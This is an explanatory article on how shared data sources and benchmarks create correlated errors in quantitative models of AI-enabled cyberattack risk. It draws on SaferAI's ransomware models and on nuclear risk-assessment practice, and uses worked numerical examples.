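# Correlated inputs in quantitative risk models of AI misuse uplift

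## How misuse risk models turn test scores into estimates of harm

A quantitative model of AI misuse estimates how much harm people will do with the help of an AI system, usually per year. The modeller splits the harm into risk factors, which are quantities that can be estimated one at a time, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, and multiplies the estimates together. Hardly any data exist yet on attacks in which AI made a measurable difference, so modellers rely mostly on tests of what AI systems can do and on the judgement of experts who look at those tests.

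Estimates of several risk factors often rely on the same test. In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. One covers ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals break into a company's network, encrypt its files and demand money. For that model Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked experts to estimate both the number of criminal groups and the groups' chance of breaking into a network from results on BountyBench. BountyBench is a benchmark that scores AI systems on a fixed set of tasks involving real software vulnerabilities. The score used for the best AI of the time came from a leaderboard without results for newer systems, and Murray and colleagues think this probably led them to underestimate the uplift.

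If a stale test score understates what an AI model can do, the risk model can underestimate both the number of groups attempting an attack and their chance of getting in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk model assumes 10 groups with a 5% chance of success per attempt, when the truth is 20 groups with a 10% chance. Each estimate is too low by a factor of two, so the computed harm is too low by a factor of four. An analyst who treats the two errors as independent will think this combination is rare, even though one stale score can cause both.

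### The risk equation

SaferAI's models all use the same equation:

annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Filling in the model for a world without useful AI gives the baseline. For ransomware against small and medium firms, Murray and colleagues start from 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and cause about $0.8 million of damage per success. This gives 128 successful attacks and roughly $102 million of damage a year. The damage per success is the sum of $650,000 for recovery and an expected ransom of $165,000, which is a 30% chance that the victim pays times an average payment of $550,000. As a sanity check, they scaled their ransom figure up to the whole population of ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that the analysis firm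 Chainalysis reported for 2024. The check is loose because it assumes that all these criminals earn about the same.

Uplift is the change in a risk factor, or in the total, when attackers use AI. It is easiest to handle as a ratio to the baseline, because when factors are multiplied together, their ratios multiply too. If AI doubled the number of actors and multiplied the chance of success by 1.5 (invented numbers again), harm would triple. Errors in the ratios multiply in the same way.

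The probability of success needs to be split further, since few people can say offhand how often a ransomware attack works. SaferAI divides it using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups what attackers do into 14 tactics, or attacker goals: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. Privilege escalation means getting administrator rights, lateral movement means spreading from one machine to others on the same network, exfiltration means sending the stolen data out, and impact in a ransomware attack means encrypting the files.

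A model keeps only the tactics whose failure would sink the attack, and it treats each one as a plain success or failure. The attacker has to succeed at all of them, so the probabilities multiply:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given step n − 1)

The product shrinks quickly as steps are added. In the ransomware baseline, the estimated chance of success is 90% for collecting the files, 90% for keeping contact with the malware and 80% for encrypting the data. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the remaining steps gives 6.4% for the whole chain. The "given" in the formula means that experts estimate each step assuming the attacker has completed the one before, so the estimate for spreading through a network applies to an attacker who is already inside it.

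Because the formula treats each step as all-or-nothing, it can't represent an intruder who gains initial access but leaves traces that make every later step harder. Murray and colleagues accept this loss of detail because finer distinctions would multiply the number of estimates they have to ask for.

### From a benchmark score to a distribution of harm

The full procedure has six steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes them for AI risks in general, and SaferAI's cyber report then carries them out.

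The modellers first choose scenarios. They combine types of attacker, target and method from their lists, which gives 560 combinations, and narrow these to nine by asking which attacks have been common, which are realistic and where AI is likely to help. They classify attackers on a scale of operational capacity from the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from OC1, an amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days, through OC3, about ten professionals with up to $1 million, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

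| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Small and medium firms, regional banks | Deceptive emails, then altered invoices |
| Data breach | OC2 | Organisations rich in data, such as clinics and law firms | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion |
| Initial access broker | OC2 | Small and medium firms | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
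| Ransomware, small firms | OC3 | Firms with revenue of $10–50 million | Flaw in a public web application, then data theft and encryption |
| Ransomware, large firms | OC3 | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | The same |
| Small infrastructure | OC4 | Regional electricity distributor | Sabotage of control systems |
| Large infrastructure | OC4 | Multi-state electricity utility | The same |
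| Espionage | OC5 | Large aerospace and weapons contractor | Malware that keeps rewriting itself |

The second step builds the equation for each scenario, and the third fills in the baseline, mostly from incident reports, industry surveys and case studies. In the baseline, any AI the attackers have could not solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. One outside expert reviewed each baseline model. To test whether such a review catches errors, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a reviewer. He objected to all three. This is some evidence that one reviewer paid attention, but it does little to show whether the other nine probabilities were right.

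In the fourth step, the modellers pick an indicator for each risk factor, meaning a measurement of the AI system that can be used to estimate that factor. SaferAI reviewed about two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two.

Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the player must break into a system or break a cipher to find a hidden string. They cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics and exploitation. Cybench measures each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

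BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws (the ranked list in SaferAI's appendix has 47 entries). An AI system can attempt to detect, exploit or patch each flaw, and SaferAI used the detection results. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had a large language model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the rankings, and had an expert check part of the result.

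The ranking lets a single task stand for a whole level of ability. An AI system is "at" a given task if it reliably solves that task and every easier one but mostly fails at harder ones. Real systems don't fit this pattern so neatly. The system behind SaferAI's BountyBench figure solved five tasks, at places 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the ranking, and SaferAI treated this as equivalent to solving every task up to place 14. Any error from this conversion affects every factor that experts estimated from BountyBench.

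In the fifth step, experts answer the question "If the AI can solve tasks up to X, what is the value of Y?", where X is a benchmark task and Y is a risk factor, such as the number of criminal groups or the chance of getting administrator rights. Murray and colleagues encourage the experts to consider what else an AI that could solve the task would be able to do. This is sensible because some of the tasks have little in common with the attack steps, but it also means that each expert's general view of AI ability affects all of their answers.

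For the small-firm ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts answered in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each answer gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert gave 50 such answers per round, one for each of ten risk factors at five levels of ability. Repeating this for all nine scenarios was not feasible, so for the other eight a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was prompted to answer in the role of five different security specialists. In the ransomware scenario, the only one where the two groups could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70% lower.

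The sixth step combines all the answers into one distribution of harm. The ranges in SaferAI's models express only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. For example, nobody knows the true average chance that a ransomware group gets into a small firm. The ranges don't express chance variation, which would leave the outcome of a particular attack uncertain even if everyone knew that average exactly.

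To carry this uncertainty through the equation, the modelers fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws one value for every risk factor, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of harm. For small-firm ransomware with the AI of late 2025, 100,000 draws from the simulated experts' answers gave a most likely harm of about $103 million a year, with a 5th percentile of about $9 million and a 95th of about $1.7 billion. The model's real output is this range, which spans a factor of about 200. Its width depends on whether high draws for one factor tend to come with high draws for another.

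A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it. In SaferAI's networks, the benchmark scores are at the top, with arrows to the risk factors that experts estimated from them.

### What the nine models gave

With the best AI of October 2025, estimated total risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing, where the simulated experts cited AI's usefulness for writing personalised emails and gathering information about victims. The estimates were much higher still for an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks in the study. All four risk factors contributed to the increase, in proportions that varied by scenario, so an error shared by several of them could distort a large part of the result.

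SaferAI seems to think that "seven of nine" should carry less weight than it appears to. It attributes the two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large firms, partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to an artefact. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts gave much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places by more than a factor of ten.

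Murray and colleagues therefore "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". They think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first.

A small forerunner of SaferAI's nine models, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), linked performance on the Cybench benchmark to a single risk factor, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating malware for an attack on a large American company. The study gave experts a baseline of 25% without AI. They estimated 30–35% with the AI of that time and 40–65% with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. Because the model has only one factor, it can't have the problem of shared inputs, which arises when someone uses the same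 benchmark to estimate a second factor and multiplies the two.

Researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, have made similar estimates for bioterrorism (Luca Righetti, 2025) and computer worms (John Halstead and Righetti, 2025). According to Murray and colleagues, the researchers start with a hypothetical test result, such as AI raising the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. They then estimate how much more likely this makes a given catastrophe, such as an epidemic set off by a lone terrorist.

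### Two kinds of dependence

"Dependence" can mean two different things in these models, and a method that deals with one may do nothing about the other.

Suppose a commuter takes a bus and then a train, and wants to know how often both run on time. Snow delays both, so when the bus is late, the train is probably late too. This is called dependence between events, which means that one outcome makes another more or less likely. The commuter can account for it by checking how often the train is on time on days when the bus is on time.

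Now suppose the commuter took both punctuality figures from one website, which counts anything less than ten minutes late as on time. Both figures are too high. This is dependence between estimates, because learning that one figure is wrong is a reason to think the other is wrong in the same direction. The estimates would be dependent even in a town without snow, where the train was no more likely to be late when the bus was late. Using the train's record on days when the bus was on time doesn't fix the problem if that record comes from the same website.

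Correlation, the usual measure of how closely two quantities move together, applies to both kinds. It runs from −1, where one always falls as the other rises, to 1, where they rise and fall in step, and is 0 for unrelated quantities. Anyone who reports a correlation therefore has to say which quantities it relates. The correlation between late buses and late trains can be measured by watching them run, but the correlation between two errors in the commuter's figures depends on where the figures came from and can't be found by watching the snow.

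In a cyberattack, a thief who has administrator rights will find it easier to spread through the network. SaferAI's model conditions each step on the previous one to account for this dependence between events. But an expert can answer each conditional question carefully and still base all the answers on the same mistaken idea of what the AI can do. The simulation has to represent that shared error separately, by correlating the values it draws. If a draw has a high chance of getting administrator rights because the AI is more capable than its test score indicates, the same draw should also have a high chance of initial access and more criminal groups.

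## Listing what the risk factors have in common

The modeller first identifies the sources of each risk factor, which can be benchmarks, surveys, groups of experts or assumptions. The modeller then lists the factors as the rows of a table and the sources as the columns, and marks each source that a factor depends on. Any source with two or more marks in its column is a shared input.

The modeller usually has to trace each number further back than its citation. If the number was calculated, this means finding out where everything in the calculation came from. If it came from an expert, it means finding out what information the expert had. The tracing can stop at a measurement, or at an assumption made without further evidence.

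### The table for the ransomware model

In SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms, experts estimated ten risk factors, each from one benchmark. Murray and colleagues used BountyBench for the number of criminal groups, the attempts per group, initial access, execution (running malicious code on the victim's machines) and privilege escalation. They used Cybench for lateral movement, file encryption, the chance that the victim pays, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery.

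To save the experts' time, SaferAI didn't ask about steps with a baseline of at least 85%. The skipped steps were reconnaissance and resource development (both 100%), collection and command and control (both 90%), and discovery and exfiltration (both 85%). These six steps keep their baseline values however capable the AI is. This can't leave out much uplift, because even if AI raised all six to 100%, a successful attack would be only 1.7 times as likely.

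The baseline values also share sources, which are easy to miss because they are scattered through many pages of notes. Murray and colleagues used figures from ransomware surveys of IT managers by Sophos, a security company, for the number of groups, the encryption step, the ransom and the recovery cost. Sophos asked each company about its most significant attack, which may have made the figures for both the ransom and the recovery cost too high.

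The assumption that 30% of victims pay is the baseline for the chance of payment, goes into the expected ransom, and helps determine how many attacks a group needs to make a living. Two factors depend on the number of affiliates of LockBit, which supplied ransomware to other criminal groups (the affiliates) in return for a share of the ransom. The notes for three of the attack steps cite a figure that about half of companies have software for detecting intruders across their systems, though the figure may not apply to small firms.

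| Risk factor | BountyBench | Cybench | Expert panel | Sophos surveys | 30% payment rate | LockBit affiliates | Detection software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | × | | × | × | | × | |
| Attempts per group | × | | × | | × | × | |
| Initial access | × | | × | | | | |
| Execution | × | | × | | | | × |
| Privilege escalation | × | | × | | | | |
| Lateral movement | | × | × | | | | × |
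| Encryption | | × | × | × | | | |
| Chance of payment | | × | × | | × | | |
| Size of ransom | | × | × | × | × | | |
| Recovery cost | | × | × | × | | | |
| Discovery | | | | | | | × |
| Other five steps | | | | | | | |

A column for SaferAI's own team would have a mark in every row, since the team chose all the baseline values.

The table shows which factors a known error affects. The "best AI" in SaferAI's results is two systems, since the Cybench score came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the outdated BountyBench score came from an older OpenAI system. The outdated score affects the five factors in the BountyBench column but not those in the Cybench column. The BountyBench score also counts a task as solved if the AI succeeded in any of three attempts, which slightly overstates its ability. These two errors have opposite effects, but each shifts all five factors together.

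A shared source can also make errors partly cancel. Murray and colleagues used the size of LockBit's network to estimate how many criminal groups there are, and divided LockBit's victims by its roughly 190 affiliates to estimate how often each one succeeds. If LockBit had fewer affiliates than that, the first estimate is too high and the second too low, so multiplying them removes part of the error.

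The number of attempts and the chance of success are linked in the same way. Little data exists on failed attacks, so the team estimated the number of attempts from successful ones. They assumed that each criminal succeeds three or four times a year and that 10% of attempts succeed, which gives about 35 attempts a year per person and 350 for a group of ten. For the same number of successes, a lower success rate means more attempts. The team's step-by-step estimate of the success rate was later 6.4%, which would imply about 550 attempts. They settled on 200, mainly because of a separate estimate of how many attacks a group has the staff for. But 200 attempts at 6.4% give about 13 successes a year, while the historical figures imply about 35. Someone who checked the two factors separately could easily miss this mismatch.

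### The same five tasks for every factor

The human experts worked with five tasks from each benchmark and the simulated experts with ten. Murray and colleagues chose tasks at regular intervals along the difficulty ranking, then swapped some for their neighbours to cover a wider range of skills. Every factor in a benchmark's column uses the same sample, so one badly ranked task can distort five factors.

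SaferAI's appendix may contain an example. The best AI was at place 14 in BountyBench's difficulty ranking, so the team needed the hardest sampled task below that level for the human experts' estimates. It chose one involving the chat program LibreChat. The text puts this task at place 13, but the list of sampled tasks puts it at place 16. If 16 is right, the team should have used the next easier task in the sample, which is at place 3. All five BountyBench factors would then probably be too high in the version of the model that uses human estimates.

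Small samples also force the modeller to round. SaferAI put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about place 20 of 42 on Cybench. The nearest sampled task below that was at place 19 for the simulated experts but 11 for the human experts. The version of the risk model that uses human experts therefore represents the same AI as less capable, which affects all five Cybench factors.

The choice of tasks may explain one of SaferAI's findings. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply between the easiest and hardest BountyBench tasks than between the easiest and hardest Cybench tasks. Murray and colleagues can't tell whether this is because BountyBench is more relevant to its risk factors or because its five tasks cover a wider range of difficulty.

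### Benchmarks that stand in for other skills

Most of the benchmarks that SaferAI reviewed failed its selection criteria, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model grade the answers. SaferAI therefore used the remaining two for every factor in all nine models, though neither tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving away money or access). Even the estimates for phishing, where the increase in risk was largest, come from an AI's performance on security puzzles and software flaws.

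The ransomware model has the same problem. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays, because some of its tasks involve cryptography and better encryption may strengthen the criminals' negotiating position. They concede that neither of the two benchmarks is ideal for this, and that the size of the ransom probably has little to do with performance on either.

Because they had so little evidence, the human experts disagreed more about the chance of payment than about most other steps. One argument was that AI models that were good at coding used to be good at negotiating too, because they got most of their abilities from the same training on large amounts of text. Newer models get more training aimed at technical tasks, so they can become much better at coding without becoming much better at writing. An expert's position on this will affect their estimate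 of every factor that lacks a suitable benchmark, so it should have its own column, with a heading such as "how far ability carries over between skills".

A mark in the table doesn't show how much a source matters. The simulated experts' most likely ransom was about $627,000 with the AI of late 2025 and $625,000 with an AI that could solve all the sampled tasks, so Cybench evidently had little influence on their answer. But their most likely number of groups, which they estimated from BountyBench, rose from 12 to 18.

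Using several benchmarks for each factor would help, but it would multiply the work. With five levels of ability on each of two benchmarks, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations per factor instead of five, or 250 estimates for the ransomware model instead of 50.

### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts to recruit its panel of nine. If those who accepted were more impressed by AI than those who declined, the panel's estimates of all ten factors would be too high.

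The five simulated experts were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each description included a professional background and a bias, such as conservative estimates of what attackers can do. Different instructions can change which considerations a language model emphasises, but all five roles belong in one column because they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and shared its training data and gaps in knowledge.

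The simulated and human experts' probabilities were never more than 15% apart, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Both sets of experts saw the baseline values before they answered, and probabilities can't go above 100%. For encryption, with a baseline of 80%, anyone who thinks AI helps has to answer between 80% and 100%. Quantities such as the number of groups have no such ceiling, and the simulated and human estimates of those were much further apart.

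The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts. Murray and colleagues suggest that this could be genuine agreement or a sign that the roles were too similar, and the reasons each group gave point towards the second explanation. The human estimates for lateral movement varied widely. Some experts thought an AI that could automate hours of skilled work would help a lot, while others doubted that it could do better than experienced criminals. The simulated experts nearly all argued that the layout of the victim's network sets the limit, whatever the AI can do. The human experts were also divided on the chance of payment, but the simulated experts agreed that AI would make almost no difference to it.

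A second round of estimates didn't noticeably improve the simulated experts' answers either. For some factors, they predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the prompt specified that this AI could also solve all the easier ones.

Even language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the average about the same. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

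*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models that share a developer or architecture, and also between more accurate models. The questions may partly explain the higher agreement between accurate models, because some wrong answers are close to the right one and any good model could easily choose them. But if sharing a developer makes two models' errors more alike, the errors of one model playing five roles should be even more alike.

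A standard formula shows how much information correlated experts provide. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, their average is as good as the average of this many independent experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nobody seems to have measured r for SaferAI's simulated experts. If it were 0.77, as it was for the three different models, the five would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts. Adding more roles would hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or 1.3. Nine human experts with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 3.5.

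### Why a second benchmark may not be a second source

Half of the ten factors use BountyBench and half use Cybench, but the two halves are probably not independent, because AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which the correlation between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.56 in one and 0.73 in the other.

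Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities, called factors, that could explain such correlations. These factors are unrelated to the risk factors in the model. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single general ability accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Each benchmark's correlation with that ability, called its loading, was above 0.76.

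If one general ability is the only thing that benchmarks have in common, the correlation between two of them is the product of their loadings on it. Any two of these ten would then correlate at 0.58 or higher. A benchmark's squared loading is the share of its variation that the general ability explains. The unexplained share averages 25% here and could be as high as 42% for a single benchmark. It comes from specific skills and measurement noise.

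*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places AI models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is useful for following overall progress, but it can't show that a model is unusually good at one kind of task.

Researchers disagree about whether one ability is enough to explain benchmark scores. One of the earlier studies found a separate ability for reasoning. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examines benchmarks of economically useful work and finds that looking for structure in the scores leads to a different conclusion from checking how well a single index predicts scores on a held-out benchmark.

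None of these figures can go straight into a cyber risk model. They describe general benchmarks, and no one appears to have published the correlation between Cybench and BountyBench. They also come from sets that mix weak and strong models, which raises the correlations. The correlations would probably be lower among the few best models, which differ little in general ability.

Correlated scores don't imply correlated errors. Two thermometers in a garden rise and fall together because both follow the weather, even if both are accurate. But a second thermometer still doesn't measure humidity. Similarly, if Cybench mostly measures general ability, it adds little evidence about lateral movement beyond what BountyBench already provides.

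Two cyber benchmarks may also have something in common beyond general ability, such as knowledge of software flaws. With enough data, a modeller could check this by calculating the correlation that remains once general ability is held fixed:

remaining correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁g × r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²) × (1 − r₂g²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two cyber benchmarks, and r₁g and r₂g are their correlations with general ability. If all three were 0.8 (an invented figure), the correlation remaining after accounting for general ability would be 0.44, so the two benchmarks would share more than general ability. The calculation needs scores for many AI systems on both benchmarks, which are hard to get because BountyBench's leaderboard is out of date. Until those scores are available, it's safer to add a column for general AI ability and mark all ten factors in it.

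### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is probably to stop tracing sources too early. For example, a modeller might record "historical data" as the source for the number of attempts and miss that the calculation also assumes a success rate. A table in which most columns have a single mark is a sign of this mistake, because public data on cybercrime is scarce and modellers keep returning to the same few reports.

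Columns can also be too broad. If the modeller labels a column "industry reports", nearly every factor will get a mark, and the table won't show which factors a given error would affect. Each column should name something specific enough to be wrong in one particular way, such as a survey that asked only about the worst attacks.

Modellers can also mistake agreement between estimates for independent confirmation. SaferAI converted Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench result into a level of ability in three ways and got almost the same answer each time. All three used figures from the same document by the model's developer, so their agreement supports the conversion but not the Cybench score itself. SaferAI's check on total ransom payments has a milder form of this problem, because the total came from Chainalysis, which was also one of the sources for the 30% payment rate.

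The modeller can test the finished table simply by changing one source and seeing which factors change. If halving the number of LockBit affiliates changes only the number of groups, someone has probably typed in the number of attempts as a fixed value, and the model has lost the link between the two.

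## What dependence does to the computed risk

How a shared input affects the computed risk depends on how the model combines the factors that rely on it. If the model multiplies them, a modeller who treats their errors as independent will usually get an average risk that is too low. If the attacker needs only one of several routes to work, the same mistake makes the estimated chance of success too high.

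### Steps that must all succeed

For two uncertain quantities X and Y, the average of their product is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

E[X] is the expected value of X, the average of its possible values weighted by how likely each is. Cov(X, Y), the covariance, is the expected value of (X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y]). It is positive if Y tends to be above its average when X is above its own, and it equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. A modeller who estimates E[XY] by multiplying the two averages leaves out the covariance.

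In the earlier example of invented criminal groups, suppose that the AI's test score is equally likely to be accurate or stale. If it is accurate, 10 groups make one attempt each and succeed 5% of the time, for an average of 0.5 successes. If it is stale, 20 groups make one attempt each and succeed 10% of the time, for an average of 2. The expected number of successes is therefore 1.25. Multiplying the average number of groups (15) by the average success rate (7.5%) gives only 1.125, which is too low by 0.125, the covariance between the two factors.

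The gap is small because this example has only two factors, each uncertain by a factor of two. In another invented example, an attack has three steps, and the AI's real ability is equally likely to be high or low. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 if the ability is high and 0.2 if it is low. The whole attack then works with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 or 0.2³ = 0.008, which average to 0.26. A modeller who averages each step separately gets 0.5 per step and 0.5³ = 0.125 for the attack, less than half the right answer.

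A Monte Carlo simulation makes the same mistake if it draws the probability of each step separately:

| Steps drawn as "high" | Chance that the attack works | Share of draws, steps drawn separately | Share of draws, one shared ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.512 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Two | 0.128 | 3/8 | 0 |
| One | 0.032 | 3/8 | 0 |
| None | 0.008 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 0.125 | 0.26 |

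In three quarters of the separate draws, the AI has high ability at one step and low ability at another, which the example rules out.

The error grows with the number of steps in the attack. With ten steps, the correct probability of success is about 0.054, but multiplying the separate averages gives about 0.001. Almost all of the 0.054 comes from the high-ability case, where the attack works about 11% of the time. For a long chain of steps, the average risk therefore depends mostly on how likely the AI is to be much better than expected.

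The effect of dependence also varies with how uncertain the modeller is about each step. If the two possible values were 0.7 and 0.9 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the three-step attack would succeed with probability 0.54, while multiplying the separate averages would give 0.51, a difference few people would care about. With ten steps, the two figures would be 0.19 and 0.11.

In these examples the steps are independent once the AI's ability is known, but for someone who doesn't know the ability, success at one step is evidence about the next. In the 0.8 and 0.2 example, success at the first step makes high ability more likely, which raises the chance of success at the second from 0.5 to 0.68. If experts reason this way, their conditional estimates can already include part of the effect of the shared error.

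Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, call dependence between events "lower-level" and dependence between the estimates of their probabilities "upper-level". They combined two uncertain probabilities while varying each kind of dependence, and found that upper-level dependence can affect the result as much as lower-level dependence. They also think analysts generally assume upper-level independence without discussing it. Nuclear engineers are a partial exception, since they have dealt with one special case of upper-level dependence for decades.

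### The state-of-knowledge correlation

*Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (Apostolakis and Kaplan, 1981) describes the problem. In a probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant, analysts work out which combinations of failures would damage the reactor core and how often each should occur. They rarely have separate data for every part, so they usually estimate one pump's failure rate from experience with all similar pumps. If that pooled estimate is too low, it is too low for every pump in the plant.

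Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers it in NUREG-1855. The current revision, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), works through a case with Apostolakis and Kaplan's data.

Two motorised valves sit in parallel, and the system fails only if both fail to open. The average estimate of a valve's failure probability is 0.0015, and squaring it gives 2.25 failures per million demands. But the two valves have the same unknown failure probability, X, so the system fails with probability X². The expected value of X² is

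E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X)

This is the product rule with Y = X, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. With the published data it comes to 6 failures per million, so an analyst who ignores the correlation underestimates the average by a factor of 2.7. The analyst also underestimates the variance of the system's failure probability by a factor of about 51, and its standard deviation by a factor of about seven. Both errors grow if more than two valves have to fail together or if X is more uncertain.

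Ignoring the correlation can also remove risks from the model. Plant models contain so many combinations of failures that analysts drop those below some cut-off, such as one in a billion per year. Drouin and colleagues point out that a combination can fall below the cut-off solely because the analyst ignored the correlation when calculating its frequency. A misuse modeller who discards scenarios with a low computed risk can make the same mistake. The ten-step attack above would look negligible if the modeller ignored the correlation and computed its risk as 0.001 instead of 0.054.

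The guidance warns analysts not to confuse the state-of-knowledge correlation with common-cause failure, such as a single fault that disables both valves at once. Common-cause failure is dependence between events, and an analyst who has allowed for it still has to account for the correlation. The two can also involve different sets of parts. A common-cause group might contain the pumps of one system, while the pooled failure rate applies to every pump of that type in the plant.

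The valve case is extreme in that the correlation is 1, because two identical valves estimated from one data set have exactly the same error. The number of criminal groups and the chance of initial access are different quantities that share only part of their error, so a misuse model will usually need a correlation between 0 and 1.

Even so, independence remains a common assumption. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) counts the idea that analysts may ignore correlations as one of the "pernicious myths" of risk analysis. It notes that even analysts who know better sometimes ignore dependence because they have no data on it. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) still describes independence as a very common assumption that rarely gets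 scrutiny, although inputs often share data sources and expert judgements.

### When ignoring dependence overstates the risk

Suppose an attacker can get into a network by phishing or through a software flaw, and needs only one of them to work. With the same invented abilities as before, each route succeeds with probability 0.8 if ability is high and 0.2 if it is low. The probability that at least one route works is then 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 for high ability and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for low ability. The average is 0.66, but a modeller who averages each route's probability before combining them gets 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

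The general rule for two routes is

P(at least one works) = P(A) + P(B) − P(both work)

A shared input makes both routes more likely to work, for the same reason that it helps an attack with several steps. This doesn't help an attacker who needs only one route. Both routes are also more likely to fail together, so the second is a poorer backup than it appears.

Repeated attempts are alternatives too, if the model estimates the chance of at least one success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that terrorists make 20 attempts at an attack, and that the chance of success per attempt is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. A modeller who uses the average of 10% would put the chance of at least one success at 88%. The right answer is 58%, because if the true figure is 1%, all 20 attempts will probably fail. The expected number of successes is 2 whether or not the modeller uses the average. SaferAI's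 cyber models estimate expected annual harm, so they don't have this problem, but a model of a single catastrophe could.

Many attacks combine steps and alternatives, so ignoring a shared ability can overstate or understate their risk. Suppose that each step has two alternative routes, with the same probabilities as above. With two steps, the right answer is 0.53 and separate averages give 0.56, which overstates the risk. With three steps, the right answer is 0.47 and separate averages give 0.42, which understates it. A modeller can't tell which way the error goes from the list of shared inputs alone, and has to run the calculation both ways.

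Multiplying the averages can also overestimate the risk if the errors in the two factors go in opposite directions. In the criminal groups example, suppose there are now either 10 groups, each with a 10% chance of success, or 20 groups, each with a 5% chance. Both cases give one expected success. The product of the averages is still 1.125, and a simulation that draws the two factors separately will also produce values as low as 0.5 and as high as 2. Ignoring a negative correlation therefore makes the average too high and the range too wide.

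Modellers sometimes derive two factors from one total, as Murray and colleagues did when they estimated the number of attempts from past successes. If a modeller then varies the success rate and the number of attempts separately, the simulation will include many combinations that contradict the total.

### Actors, attempts and damage

Probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits how much a shared error can distort the computed risk. If two steps each have an average chance of 0.8, their product averages 0.64 when the errors are independent. Correlation can raise that to 0.8 at most, because an attack can't succeed more often than either of its steps. Ignoring the correlation therefore understates the product by a factor of at most 1.25. The understatement can be larger when the probabilities are small, as in the valve example, or when the chain is long.

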